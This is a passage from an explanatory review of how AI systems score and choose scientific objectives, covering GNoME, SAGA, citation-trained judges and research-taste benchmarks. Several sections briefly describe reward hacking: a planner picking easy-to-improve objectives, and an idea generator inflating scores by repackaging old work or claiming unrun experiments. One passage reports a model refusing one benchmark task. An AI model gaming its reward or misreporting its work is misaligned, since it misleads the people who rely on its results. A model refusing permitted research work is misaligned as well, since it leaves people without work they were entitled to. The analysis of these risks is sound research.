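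*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) also offers some support. It compared 5,000 public GNoME entries with crystals added to the main experimental database since 1980. Only 3.6% used the same set of elements as any of those crystals, although 77% combined their elements in familiar proportions. The 5,000 entries were curated, so they may make the full list look more novel than it is.

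The 736 crystals are good evidence that low calculated energy is some guide to what chemists can make, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. The two sides also partly agree. Cheetham and Seshadri consider GNoME's overall compositions credible and its approach sound. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper, told Nature that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered, and described the tool as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. The evidence supports that description much better than the original claim of "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

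Stability also does not make a material useful. Cheetham and Seshadri note that many of GNoME's proposed lithium conductors contain ions such as telluride or iodide, which let lithium move easily but are usually too unstable electrochemically for a solid electrolyte. Bisht and colleagues worried about this kind of material in their battery example.

### SAGA and its two loops

If a proxy's faults become visible only during a search, one response is to revise the proxy as the search goes on. Du and colleagues built a system called SAGA to do this. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and can add background information, starting objectives and starting candidates. Four modules then take turns:

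- The **planner** turns the goal into a list of objectives, each with a description, a direction (more or less) and sometimes a weight.
- The **implementer** finds or writes a program to score each objective. It searches the web for suitable methods and tests its code. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, the planner has to propose another.
- The **optimiser** generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best, over and over, without changing the objectives. This is the inner loop.
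- The **analyser** studies how the scores changed, writes code to inspect individual candidates, and reports any problems to the planner. The planner can then revise the objectives and start the next round of the outer loop.

The analyser can also end the search, and another module can then choose the best candidates from all the rounds. In the antibiotic search, the optimiser multiplied the objective scores instead of adding them, so that high predicted activity could not make up for a zero on another objective.

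In one fully automatic antibiotic run, the analyser found that molecules with higher predicted activity tended to look less like drugs. It also noticed that 80% of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines, chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. The planner responded with a score for metabolic stability:

$$s=\max\big(0,\;1-0.15a-0.12m-0.18p-0.10c\big)$$

Here $a$ is the number of primary amines in the molecule, and $m$, $p$ and $c$ count three other vulnerable groups (morpholine rings, phenols, and aldehydes or ketones). A molecule with one amine and one phenol scores 0.67. An expert confirmed that the rule was sensible, but it is another proxy, because a molecule with none of these groups gets a perfect score even if the body breaks it down in some other way.

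SAGA also used thresholds and caps in its materials searches so that it would not keep improving one property at the expense of the rest. This resembles Simon's advice to look for something good enough, and it reduces the benefit of exploiting errors at the top of a scale.

People can take part at three levels:

| Level | What people do | What SAGA does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot | Approve or revise the analysis and the new objectives | Writes the scoring programs and runs the search |
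| Semi-pilot | Comment on the analysis | Also chooses the objectives |
| Autopilot | Set the goal | Everything after that |

The three levels of human involvement gave similar results in the antibiotic search, because the planner soon arrived at the same kinds of objective with or without help. In the design of chemical plants, less involvement led to more variable results.

### What the SAGA experiments establish

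Du and colleagues also ran the optimiser on its own with the starting objectives fixed. In the antibiotic search, it raised predicted activity but produced molecules that looked much less like drugs. In a search for permanent magnets without rare-earth elements, it improved magnetisation and supply risk but neglected stability and heat resistance. A separate plant-design program, with purity as its only objective, added equipment that did nothing. SAGA produced more balanced designs in all three cases.

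These comparisons used computed scores. In the antibiotic search, the starting objectives left out drug-likeness, although the background text given to the planner mentioned it and the final evaluation measured it. The comparison therefore shows that leaving out a known requirement does harm and that SAGA can put it back, but not that SAGA discovers requirements a chemist would have missed.

It is also unclear how much the later revisions helped. The main paper credits the metabolic-stability score with helping more molecules pass the evaluation, but according to the supplement, objectives added after the first round made no obvious difference. Stronger evidence for the objectives is that REINVENT4, an existing molecule-design program, also produced better molecules when the team gave it SAGA's final objectives.

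The laboratory tests avoid the weaknesses of computed scores. Du and colleagues tested 28 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*, together with a substance that makes its outer membrane easier to penetrate. Four compounds inhibited growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre. The most potent also worked at 16 micrograms per millilitre, but the other three needed 128. Only one of the four had little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. It is unlike any known antibiotic, but was one of the three weaker compounds. They present it as a starting point for further work on its potency and its ability to enter bacterial cells.

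In the other laboratory test, SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Three of the 24 tested bound to it, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar (lower values mean tighter binding). SAGA's combined score separated these three from the other 21 with a p-value of 0.03, while no single measure had a p-value below 0.05. With so few binders, one more could easily have changed that result.

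So the whole process, including the people involved, can produce molecules that work. We can't tell from these tests how much the evolving objectives contributed, because Du and colleagues report no laboratory tests of molecules designed with fixed objectives. The activity predictor could have contributed as much as the planner to the four successes in 28. Experts also played a large part in choosing the antibiotics. The team searched two suppliers' collections for close relatives of SAGA's designs, scored those again, and had an expert choose which to test.

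### Letting objectives vote

SAGA's planner sets a new list of objectives in each round, whereas Zhang and colleagues' system, from June 2026, keeps its old ones. To judge 3-SAT solvers, the system used 41 objectives written by language models and one formula from an expert. Each objective ranks every solver, and the system combines the rankings, giving more weight to objectives that agree with the others.

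It measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1 and reversed rankings −1. If $\tilde\tau_i$ is objective $i$'s median agreement with the others, its weight is

$$w_i\propto\max(\tilde\tau_i,0)\times0.9^{\,\text{age}_i}$$

where age counts the rounds since the system created the objective. If $R_{ij}$ is the rank that objective $i$ gives to solver $j$, counting from 0 for the best, the consensus score among $n$ solvers is

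$$C_j=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{R_{ij}}{n-1}$$

and the lowest score wins. The following example has four objectives of the same age and four solvers.

| Objective | Ranking, best first | Median agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A, B, D, C | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | D, C, B, A | −0.67 | 0 |

Solver A wins with a score of 0.08, followed by B with 0.25, C with 0.75 and D with 0.92. Using ranks limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors, because even an extremely high score counts only as a first place. The method always produces a complete ranking, but it violates Arrow's third condition, since adding another solver can reverse the order of two others.

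Agreement can also be misleading, because the vote would ignore objective 4 even if it were the only good one. Another language model, the meta-agent, therefore reviews the objectives periodically and raises or lowers their weights according to the research goal.

On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading solver from the original search needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The starting solver, after separate tuning, had solved fewer than half of its puzzles after 25 million steps, so the improvement was more than 38-fold. To find out how much the voting helped, Zhang and colleagues compared runs that used it with their runs on fixed objectives, which continued past the first 56 designs. The table gives the largest puzzle size at which each run's solvers solved more than half of the puzzles within a fixed budget.

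| Objective | New designs | Largest puzzles solved (variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting with the meta-agent | 166 | 1,280 |
| Voting without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 |
| Expert's formula, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| Expert's formula, second run | 166 | 640 |
| One formula written by a language model | 62 | 905 |

The expert's fixed formula produced the fastest solver, which needed about 497,000 steps on the largest puzzles, compared with 655,000 for the solver the vote ranked first. But a second run with the same formula got no further than 640 variables, and each kind of voting had only one run in this comparison, so luck could explain the order. The original search, which used voting and reached 1,810 variables, isn't directly comparable because it combined several earlier searches.

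The best evidence for voting is design 247, a solver that the expert's formula overrated. The formula, which extrapolates from smaller puzzles, ranked it second out of 414, although the system had tested it on no more than 320 variables. Its results on small puzzles happened to fit a smooth curve almost perfectly, so the formula gave the extrapolation a lot of weight. The vote, which also counted performance on large puzzles, ranked it 172nd.

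### Can anything stop the regress?

Both systems need some way to judge their objectives, which again raises Zhang and colleagues' worry that a system could also game an objective for choosing objectives. If SAGA's planner were rewarded whenever the optimiser's scores improved, it could get the most reward by choosing objectives on which scores are easy to improve. Another program could check for that, but somebody would then have to decide what to reward the checker for.

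Voting helps if the objectives make different mistakes. In the earlier example with bell-curve errors, suppose the designer averages $K$ proxies and that a fraction $\rho$ of each error's variance is common to all of them. The best of 1,000 candidates is then worth

$$\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+\rho+(1-\rho)/K}}$$

With 42 proxies whose errors are independent, that figure is 3.2, as good as seeing the true values. If the proxies share 80% of their error variance, it is 2.4, only 0.1 more than with one proxy.

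Zhang and colleagues' objectives were far from independent. One language model, GPT-5.2, wrote every objective except the expert's, and a group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the voting weight. The meta-agent's adjustments raised that share to 90%. In its last review, after the search had ended, the meta-agent gave no weight to the expert's formula, which had produced the fastest solver in a separate run.

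The 42 objectives also shared their data, since all the search puzzles came from a generator that builds each puzzle around a known solution. On hard puzzles built without one, the solver that had been more than 38 times faster needed about 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned starting solver. Voting among the objectives could not have revealed this, because none of them had results from such puzzles.

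A laboratory test is harder to game because a search program can't change how bacteria respond to a compound. But people still have to choose the test and interpret the result. Stopping bacteria in a dish with a chemical aid is only a proxy for curing an infection. The designers of MatterGen, the materials program, had a laboratory make one of its proposed crystals. According to *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, the product was a disordered version that closely matched a known compound. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a reanalysis that reached a similar conclusion.

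A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, caused a similar dispute. Its team reported making 41 compounds, but Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that none was new. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, told Nature that a reanalysis had confirmed the results, and that chemists normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success. The disagreement was partly about what should count as a discovery, so the experiment could not settle it.

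People therefore have to end the regress by deciding which tests count and what the results mean. Their judgments can be wrong, as the expert's formula was about design 247, but they can bring in knowledge that none of the scores contain. Cheetham and Seshadri needed only ten random entries to expose a fault in GNoME's list. Ten random entries have about a one in ten million chance of missing a fault that affects 80% of a list, but a 90% chance of missing one that affects 1%. Rare faults matter most when errors are heavy-tailed, because they can put a candidate at the top. Checking all 384,870 entries by hand is impractical, so a reviewer would do better to examine the highest-ranked candidates as well as a random sample.

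## Learning research judgment from citations and ratings, and testing it

People could judge GNoME's crystals or SAGA's molecules a few at a time, but experts cannot review every idea from a search that produces thousands. Builders can instead collect many past judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as rewards. The model's usefulness depends on whose judgments it learned from and what those people were judging.

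### Citations as votes

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations, which they treat as the research community's verdict on a paper. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. If $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations that paper $p$ receives in year $t$, its impact is

$$I(p)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

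Nobody can observe that sum, so the training data are based on the citations that papers have received so far. Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024. In each pair, one paper has significantly more citations than the other. Both come from the same field and period, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

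Their reward model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, in which the model tries each pair several times. An attempt with reward $r_i$ has a training weight of

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

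If six of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of 0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73.

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the test presents every pair in both orders and counts a pair as correct only if the model chooses correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly. The first three columns of figures come from 1,000 test pairs, and the last from 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training data end.

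| Field | 30-billion-parameter model, untrained | Same model, trained | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Trained model, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics | 79.9 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Physics | 64.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 83.3 |
| Other fields | 63.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Overall | 69.7 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 83.1 |

The trained model did as well on the later papers as on the earlier ones, so it had not just memorised which papers were popular. It also predicted which of two conference submissions got better reviews (88.5% accuracy) and which of two papers got more attention online (86.3%). A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, but reached only 70.9% there.

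Without this training, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored within about a point of the trained model overall, a gap small enough to be chance. A strong general model can evidently already predict much of what gets cited. The training is more useful for making a small judge that can be run many times with little compute. It raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 58.1% to 77.3%. But no pair contains papers with similar citation counts, so all these figures are for relatively clear cases.

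### Training an idea generator on the judge's verdicts

Tong and colleagues used the small judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. Scoring one idea in isolation is difficult, so they hold a round-robin tournament. The model writes $G$ ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. Each idea earns its share of wins. If idea $i$ beats $k_i$ of the others, its reward is

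$$r_i=\frac{k_i}{G-1}$$

Four ideas require six comparisons. An idea that beats the other three scores 1, and one that beats two of them scores 2/3.

Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward in a group is always 1/2, whether its four ideas are brilliant or poor. Rewarding wins still pushes the model towards whatever the judge prefers, but the average reward can't show whether the ideas are improving, so the researchers need a separate test.

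In that test, the trained and untrained generators each proposed one idea for each of 200 papers, and three other language models voted on which idea had more potential impact. The larger generator, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of the votes against its untrained version. On papers from later in 2025, it won 83.0%.

Much of this gain did not come from citations. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that was not trained on the citation data, and the resulting generator still won 73.0% on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the later ones. If 50% means no improvement, the untrained judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained on the first set. Learning from citations added the other 8.5 points, as measured by language models that may share the judge's preferences. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

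### What citations leave out

Some important papers attract few citations for years. Tong and colleagues' definition of impact includes later citations, but their labels count only citations received so far, so a judge trained on them would learn to rate such papers low. Citation counts also don't distinguish approval from criticism, so the GNoME paper gained citations from chemists who disputed its crystals.

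The labels cover only published work. An abstract usually reports that a method worked, while an idea generator proposes something that may fail. Because the training pairs contain no abandoned projects, the judge has little basis for learning which attractive ideas fail when tested. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, experts first preferred language models' ideas, but the advantage narrowed once people had carried the ideas out.

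Matching papers by field removes an unfair advantage for fields that cite heavily, but it also means that the judge is never trained on comparisons between fields. It can predict which of two physics papers will be cited more, but its training gives it no basis for judging whether a laboratory should work on batteries or antibiotics.

### How a judge can make its own predictions come true

Khosrowi warns that some of a recommendation system's predictions come true because scientists follow them. This warning also applies to a judge trained on citations. Suppose two papers would receive 50 and 55 citations if nobody consulted the judge, but the judge predicts that the first will receive more. Researchers who trust the judge read that paper, build on it and add 20 citations, so the final count is 70 to 55. The prediction now appears correct, and if developers retrain the judge on new citation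 data, its mistake becomes one of the labels.

The effect on measured accuracy is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of pairs that the judge would get right if nobody listened to it, and let $f$ be the share of its errors that its influence reverses. If its influence never spoils a correct prediction, the measured accuracy is

$$p+(1-p)f$$

If a judge is right 60% of the time and its verdicts influence citations enough to make half its wrong predictions come true, it will appear to be right 80% of the time. A judge that picked at random would appear perfect if everyone followed it. Tong and colleagues' results should be free of this problem, because scientists were not yet using their judge when they cited the test papers. The problem would arise once laboratories or funders relied on the judge to decide what to pursue. They could keep a random sample of its verdicts secret and measure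 accuracy on those, though the papers it openly recommends may still draw citations away from the papers in the sample.

### Asking scientists directly

Ratings avoid some of these problems because scientists can rate an idea before anyone tests it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, a language model extracted the research puzzle and the relevant background, but left out the paper's own hypotheses. Then 26 other models proposed hypotheses. Each scientist received five to rate on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

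Probability had the most influence on whether scientists would adopt an idea. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and one for novelty added 0.12. Scientists in biology and medicine put more weight on probability than social scientists did, which Bao and colleagues think reflects the high cost of failed experiments.

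Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, rating them as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Some of this preference may reflect knowledge rather than vanity, since the raters had already studied the question and their data may have supported similar ideas. But the preference remained when Bao and colleagues compared ideas with equal quality ratings, which knowledge of the answer explains less easily. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, although they didn't rate their quality any lower. A reward model trained on willingness to adopt would therefore depend on the age and status of the people who answered.

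Every model was less likely than the human authors to suggest a null hypothesis, which states that one thing has no effect on another. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, which contains few null hypotheses because journals and authors favour positive results. A judge trained on citations also learns from this literature.

To test whether language models could have replaced the 6,749 scientists, Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models gave nearly everything a moderately good score. Measures of novelty based on word choice or distance in meaning did no better than chance at picking which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel.

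This weakens the evidence for Scientific Thinker, whose ideas only language models had judged. Bao and colleagues warn that when similar models write and judge ideas, "their agreement reflects shared priors more than shared standards". The three models they used as judges were older than those Tong and colleagues used. Newer models may do better, but someone would need to check this against human ratings.

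A model trained on the ratings did better. Bao and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter language model and used the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one idea:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores $r$ to fit the scientists' choices, with an extra term that favors a bigger lead when the ratings were further apart. On new pairs, the biology version matched scientists' judgments 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing reward model matched them between 49% and 55% of the time.

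Bao and colleagues compare these figures with those for reviewers at 46 scientific conferences, who agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time. The trained model exceeds 61%, which suggests that the ratings contain a pattern a model can learn. That doesn't make it a better judge than a reviewer, because the tasks were different. The reviewers judged whole papers by other people, while the model predicted how scientists would rate short hypotheses about their own work.

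Bao and colleagues add that this pattern reflects current taste. Scientific communities revise their criteria as their fields advance, and a model fitted to one year's ratings cannot contribute to those revisions. Khosrowi similarly argues that researchers discover what they value as they work.

### Fitting the objective to one researcher

Averaging over thousands of scientists also hides their disagreements. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate reward model for each researcher. They collected 400 requests that people had submitted to an online research tool and had five language models answer each one, producing 2,000 ideas. Two researchers, each with a PhD or working towards one, rated the ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated them, giving the study five "researchers" in all.

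Each researcher's reward model then trained a small idea generator. The generator earns the predicted rating $s$ minus seven penalties:

$$R=s-\sum_{k=1}^{7}p_k$$

The penalties are for unfaithful claims, lack of novelty, infeasible plans, insignificance, incoherence, bad formatting and excessive length. Gu and colleagues added them because the generator could otherwise raise its score by repackaging old work or reporting experiments that nobody had run. Another model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score.

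The table shows how often each reward model put two ideas in the same order as a human researcher did.

| Whose ratings it had to predict | Own model | Other person's model | GPT-5.6 Terra's | Gemini 3.7 Flash's | Claude Haiku 4.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% |

For each person, the model trained on their own ratings did best, but the model trained on the other person's ratings was only two to five points behind. The models trained on language models' ratings were much worse. On these figures, whether the ratings come from a person or a language model matters more than which person they come from, although two people are too few to settle it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people gave one overall rating per idea, while the language models gave seven scores from 0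 to 100. The reward models trained on those scores also received a review of the background literature, which the ones trained on the people's ratings did not.

The two researchers then compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older but much larger model. One preferred their own generator in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. Someone choosing at random would favour the personal generators in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time. Gu and colleagues also tested whether each rater preferred its own generator to one made for another rater, which is the real test of personal taste. All six comparisons favoured the matching generator, but only the language-model raters took part.

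### Three definitions of taste, and three results

Researchers have also tried to measure AI systems' research judgment directly. Three tests from autumn 2026, all described as measuring research taste, gave results that at first seem hard to reconcile. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that the best model outperforms human experts. Zhong and colleagues find models far below the human level on IdeaTaste, which compares models' proposals with what scientists went on to publish. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), which introduces a test called SnyderBench, reports that models design better studies than a leading political scientist but mostly don't ask better questions.

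| Test | Who chooses the problem | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The people who wrote the test | Matching an expert's result with less computing time |
| IdeaTaste | The model, within a field | Resembling papers that scientists published the next year |
| SnyderBench, design | The model, within a field | A study that answers its own question convincingly |
| SnyderBench, contribution | The model, within a field | A question whose answer would teach political scientists more |

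### TasteVal and the efficient experimenter

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and their test measures the last two. The reason for measuring taste in computing time comes from the study of AI progress. A researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same machines, so *TastyBench* describes taste as "a compute efficiency multiplier".

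TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments and reads the results but cannot write or run code. A second model, the same in every run, handles the code, so the tested model gains no advantage from being good at programming. Each run may use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding model and limits, but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

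Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach that score}}{\text{hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

If the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so it has results for only seven. Each run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

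The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both rates can be correct because results usually improve more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds one point, so that a researcher has 0 points after an hour and 5.3 after 40 hours. Someone who is always a point ahead reaches 5.3 in 20 hours, which gives a multiplier of 2, but finishes with 6.3 points, only 19% more. Saying that a model has "twice the taste" of an expert therefore overstates a modest lead in results.

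Jaffe and Sherburn also looked at how the models worked. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, also among the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found that none contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the lack of new components is better explained by the tasks, or by what anyone can invent in 40 hours of computing, than by a difference between models and people.

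Every task comes with a score that the Researcher can check, so it doesn't have to specify an objective itself. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, so that the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Opus 5.0 often used public sources to assemble test data resembling what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a portion of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. No human expert tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so it is unknown whether people's results would have fallen as much.

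Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal doesn't measure skill at picking problems worth solving, and that progress in that skill may be slower. Hall and Myers object to generalising from TasteVal because AI research is, in their words, a "much cleaner" field than their own, political science. They built SnyderBench to see whether the result would hold in their field.

### IdeaTaste and the following year's papers

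Zhong and colleagues let six language models choose their own problems. The models searched a collection of literature from four areas of computing research, up to the end of 2025, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these with papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026.

To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another checks which headings match. Rare matches count for more. If a share $p_i$ of human papers finds a match under heading $i$ among other human papers, that heading has a weight of

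$$w_i=-\log_2 p_i$$

so one that half the papers match counts 1, and one that a sixteenth of them match counts 4. The score is the weighted share of headings in the human papers that some proposal matches. Scoring the human papers against one another in the same way gives the human level.

On average, the models reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for cited literature. They matched the problems and motivations in human papers much more often than the approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can identify what to work on but not how to pursue it.

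The human level is low, at about 12% of the maximum, because scientists seldom have the same idea. The scientists also had information that the models lacked. For example, two papers from summer 2026 may agree because both responded to something that happened that spring. The human papers also outnumbered the 300 proposals in a typical run, but this explains little of the gap, since much larger sets of proposals from two of the models still fell well short of the human level.

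A bigger problem is that a higher score for matching human papers didn't mean higher quality. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 of the proposals and 96 human papers without being told which was which. The table shows their overall ratings beside each model's score for matching ideas. These matching scores are averaged over the four areas and come from the method in which the agents could read one another's earlier proposals.

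| Source of the documents | Ideas matched (%) | Reviewers' rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 12.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3 | 46.9 |

The models that matched the most human ideas generally got the lowest ratings. A builder who used this matching score as a reward would have chosen Llama 4 Scout, which reviewers liked least. One possible reason is that vague proposals are easier to match. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, ran a similar test in which the older Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, while a newer Qwen model did worse. Qwen2.5 made broader forecasts, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of its advantage came from that.

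Zhong and colleagues have some evidence that the unmatched proposals were weaker. Reviewers gave them 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that matched a human paper. But the two groups' overall ratings were nearly equal, at 37.9 and 39.2. Reviewers also recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the blinding may not have prevented bias against them. The human papers also came from projects that somebody had completed and thought worth publishing, which gives them an advantage on expected success.

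*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes forecasting what will happen from choosing the next step in a particular project. For example, a scientist who foresees that everyone will work on a topic might sensibly choose a different one. The paper's own check suggests that a model may answer differently when asked to choose a direction than when asked to predict what the authors would prefer.

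### SnyderBench and the value of a question

Hall and Myers had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models could read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading figure in the field and Hall's former adviser. PhD candidates and language models then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about an important question if nobody yet knew the answer.

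GPT-4's designs won only 9% of comparisons. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, though those states may differ in many other ways. Models released in 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected, and nearly all the leading ones beat Snyder on design. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the time, according to 杨's *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results. On the value of the question, no OpenAI model won more than half its comparisons, and only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder. With 19 models in the test, one clear win may be partly due to luck.

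The 93% result for design is less decisive than it sounds. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and he had to find real data and carry out the studies, whereas a proposal can describe a perfect natural experiment that turns out not to exist.

Hall and Myers raise a deeper problem with the result for questions: the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts don't agree, a model has no target, and a score near 50% may reflect disagreement among the graders as much as any weakness in the model. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it.

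### Where the tests really disagree

Different definitions of research judgment explain most of the conflict between these results. TasteVal gives models the problem, and SnyderBench's design score judges a study only by how well it answers its own question. The best models outperform the comparison experts on both, but most models do not when graders judge the question itself.

In IdeaTaste, models came closer to people on problems than on approaches, which seems to contradict this. But IdeaTaste gives credit for taking the same approach as a human paper, whereas TasteVal gives credit for an approach that works. A model that solved a problem in a new way would do well on TasteVal and badly on IdeaTaste. IdeaTaste also tested smaller and cheaper models, while the best results on the other two tests came from the strongest models available, so part of the gap may come from the models rather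 than the definitions.

Whether question quality can serve as an objective depends on how much experts can be brought to agree about it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores, and the test includes only judgments they reported strong confidence in. Agreement on the resulting 92 pairs was an estimated 77%, so experts share at least some judgments of this kind. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, though with so few pairs its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

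Filtering out the pairs on which experts were unsure gives a reward model cleaner labels, but it may also remove the proposals for which good judgment matters most. Astronomers in the 1550s would not have confidently agreed that Copernicus's theory was worth pursuing, so a test built this way would probably have left it out.

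## Keeping ideas diverse across many agents and a whole field

The raters in these tests judged proposals one at a time or in pairs. But a laboratory with several agents, or a funder with several grants to give, has to choose a set of projects. The best set may not be the projects with the highest individual scores.

### Why separate scores can't value a set

Suppose two independent approaches to a problem have success chances of 0.5 and 0.3, and a second agent on the same approach adds nothing. Agents that score the approaches one by one will both take the first, so the chance that anyone solves the problem is 0.5. If they split up, it is

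$$1-(1-0.5)(1-0.3)=0.65$$

Adjusting the two scores doesn't help, because agents that both take the higher-scoring approach end up together whatever the scores are. The value of an approach depends on what the other agent is doing. If $V(S)$ is the chance that at least one approach in the set $S$ succeeds, adding approach $x$ is worth

$$V(S\cup\{x\})-V(S)$$

The likelier approach is worth 0.5 to the first agent that takes it and nothing to the second. The other approach is worth 0.3 if no agent is working on the likelier one, and 0.15 if one is.

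Separate scores also leave out how the approaches are related. If the 0.3 approach can work only when the 0.5 approach does, splitting up gives a 0.5 chance that at least one works, which is no gain. If the two can never both work, that chance is 0.8. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that ranking projects separately "can hide a weakness at the portfolio level", because projects that each seem sound may all depend on the same false belief.

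Doubling up is sometimes right. If a second agent raised the first approach's chance from 0.5 to 0.7, both agents should work on it.

### Using credit to spread people out

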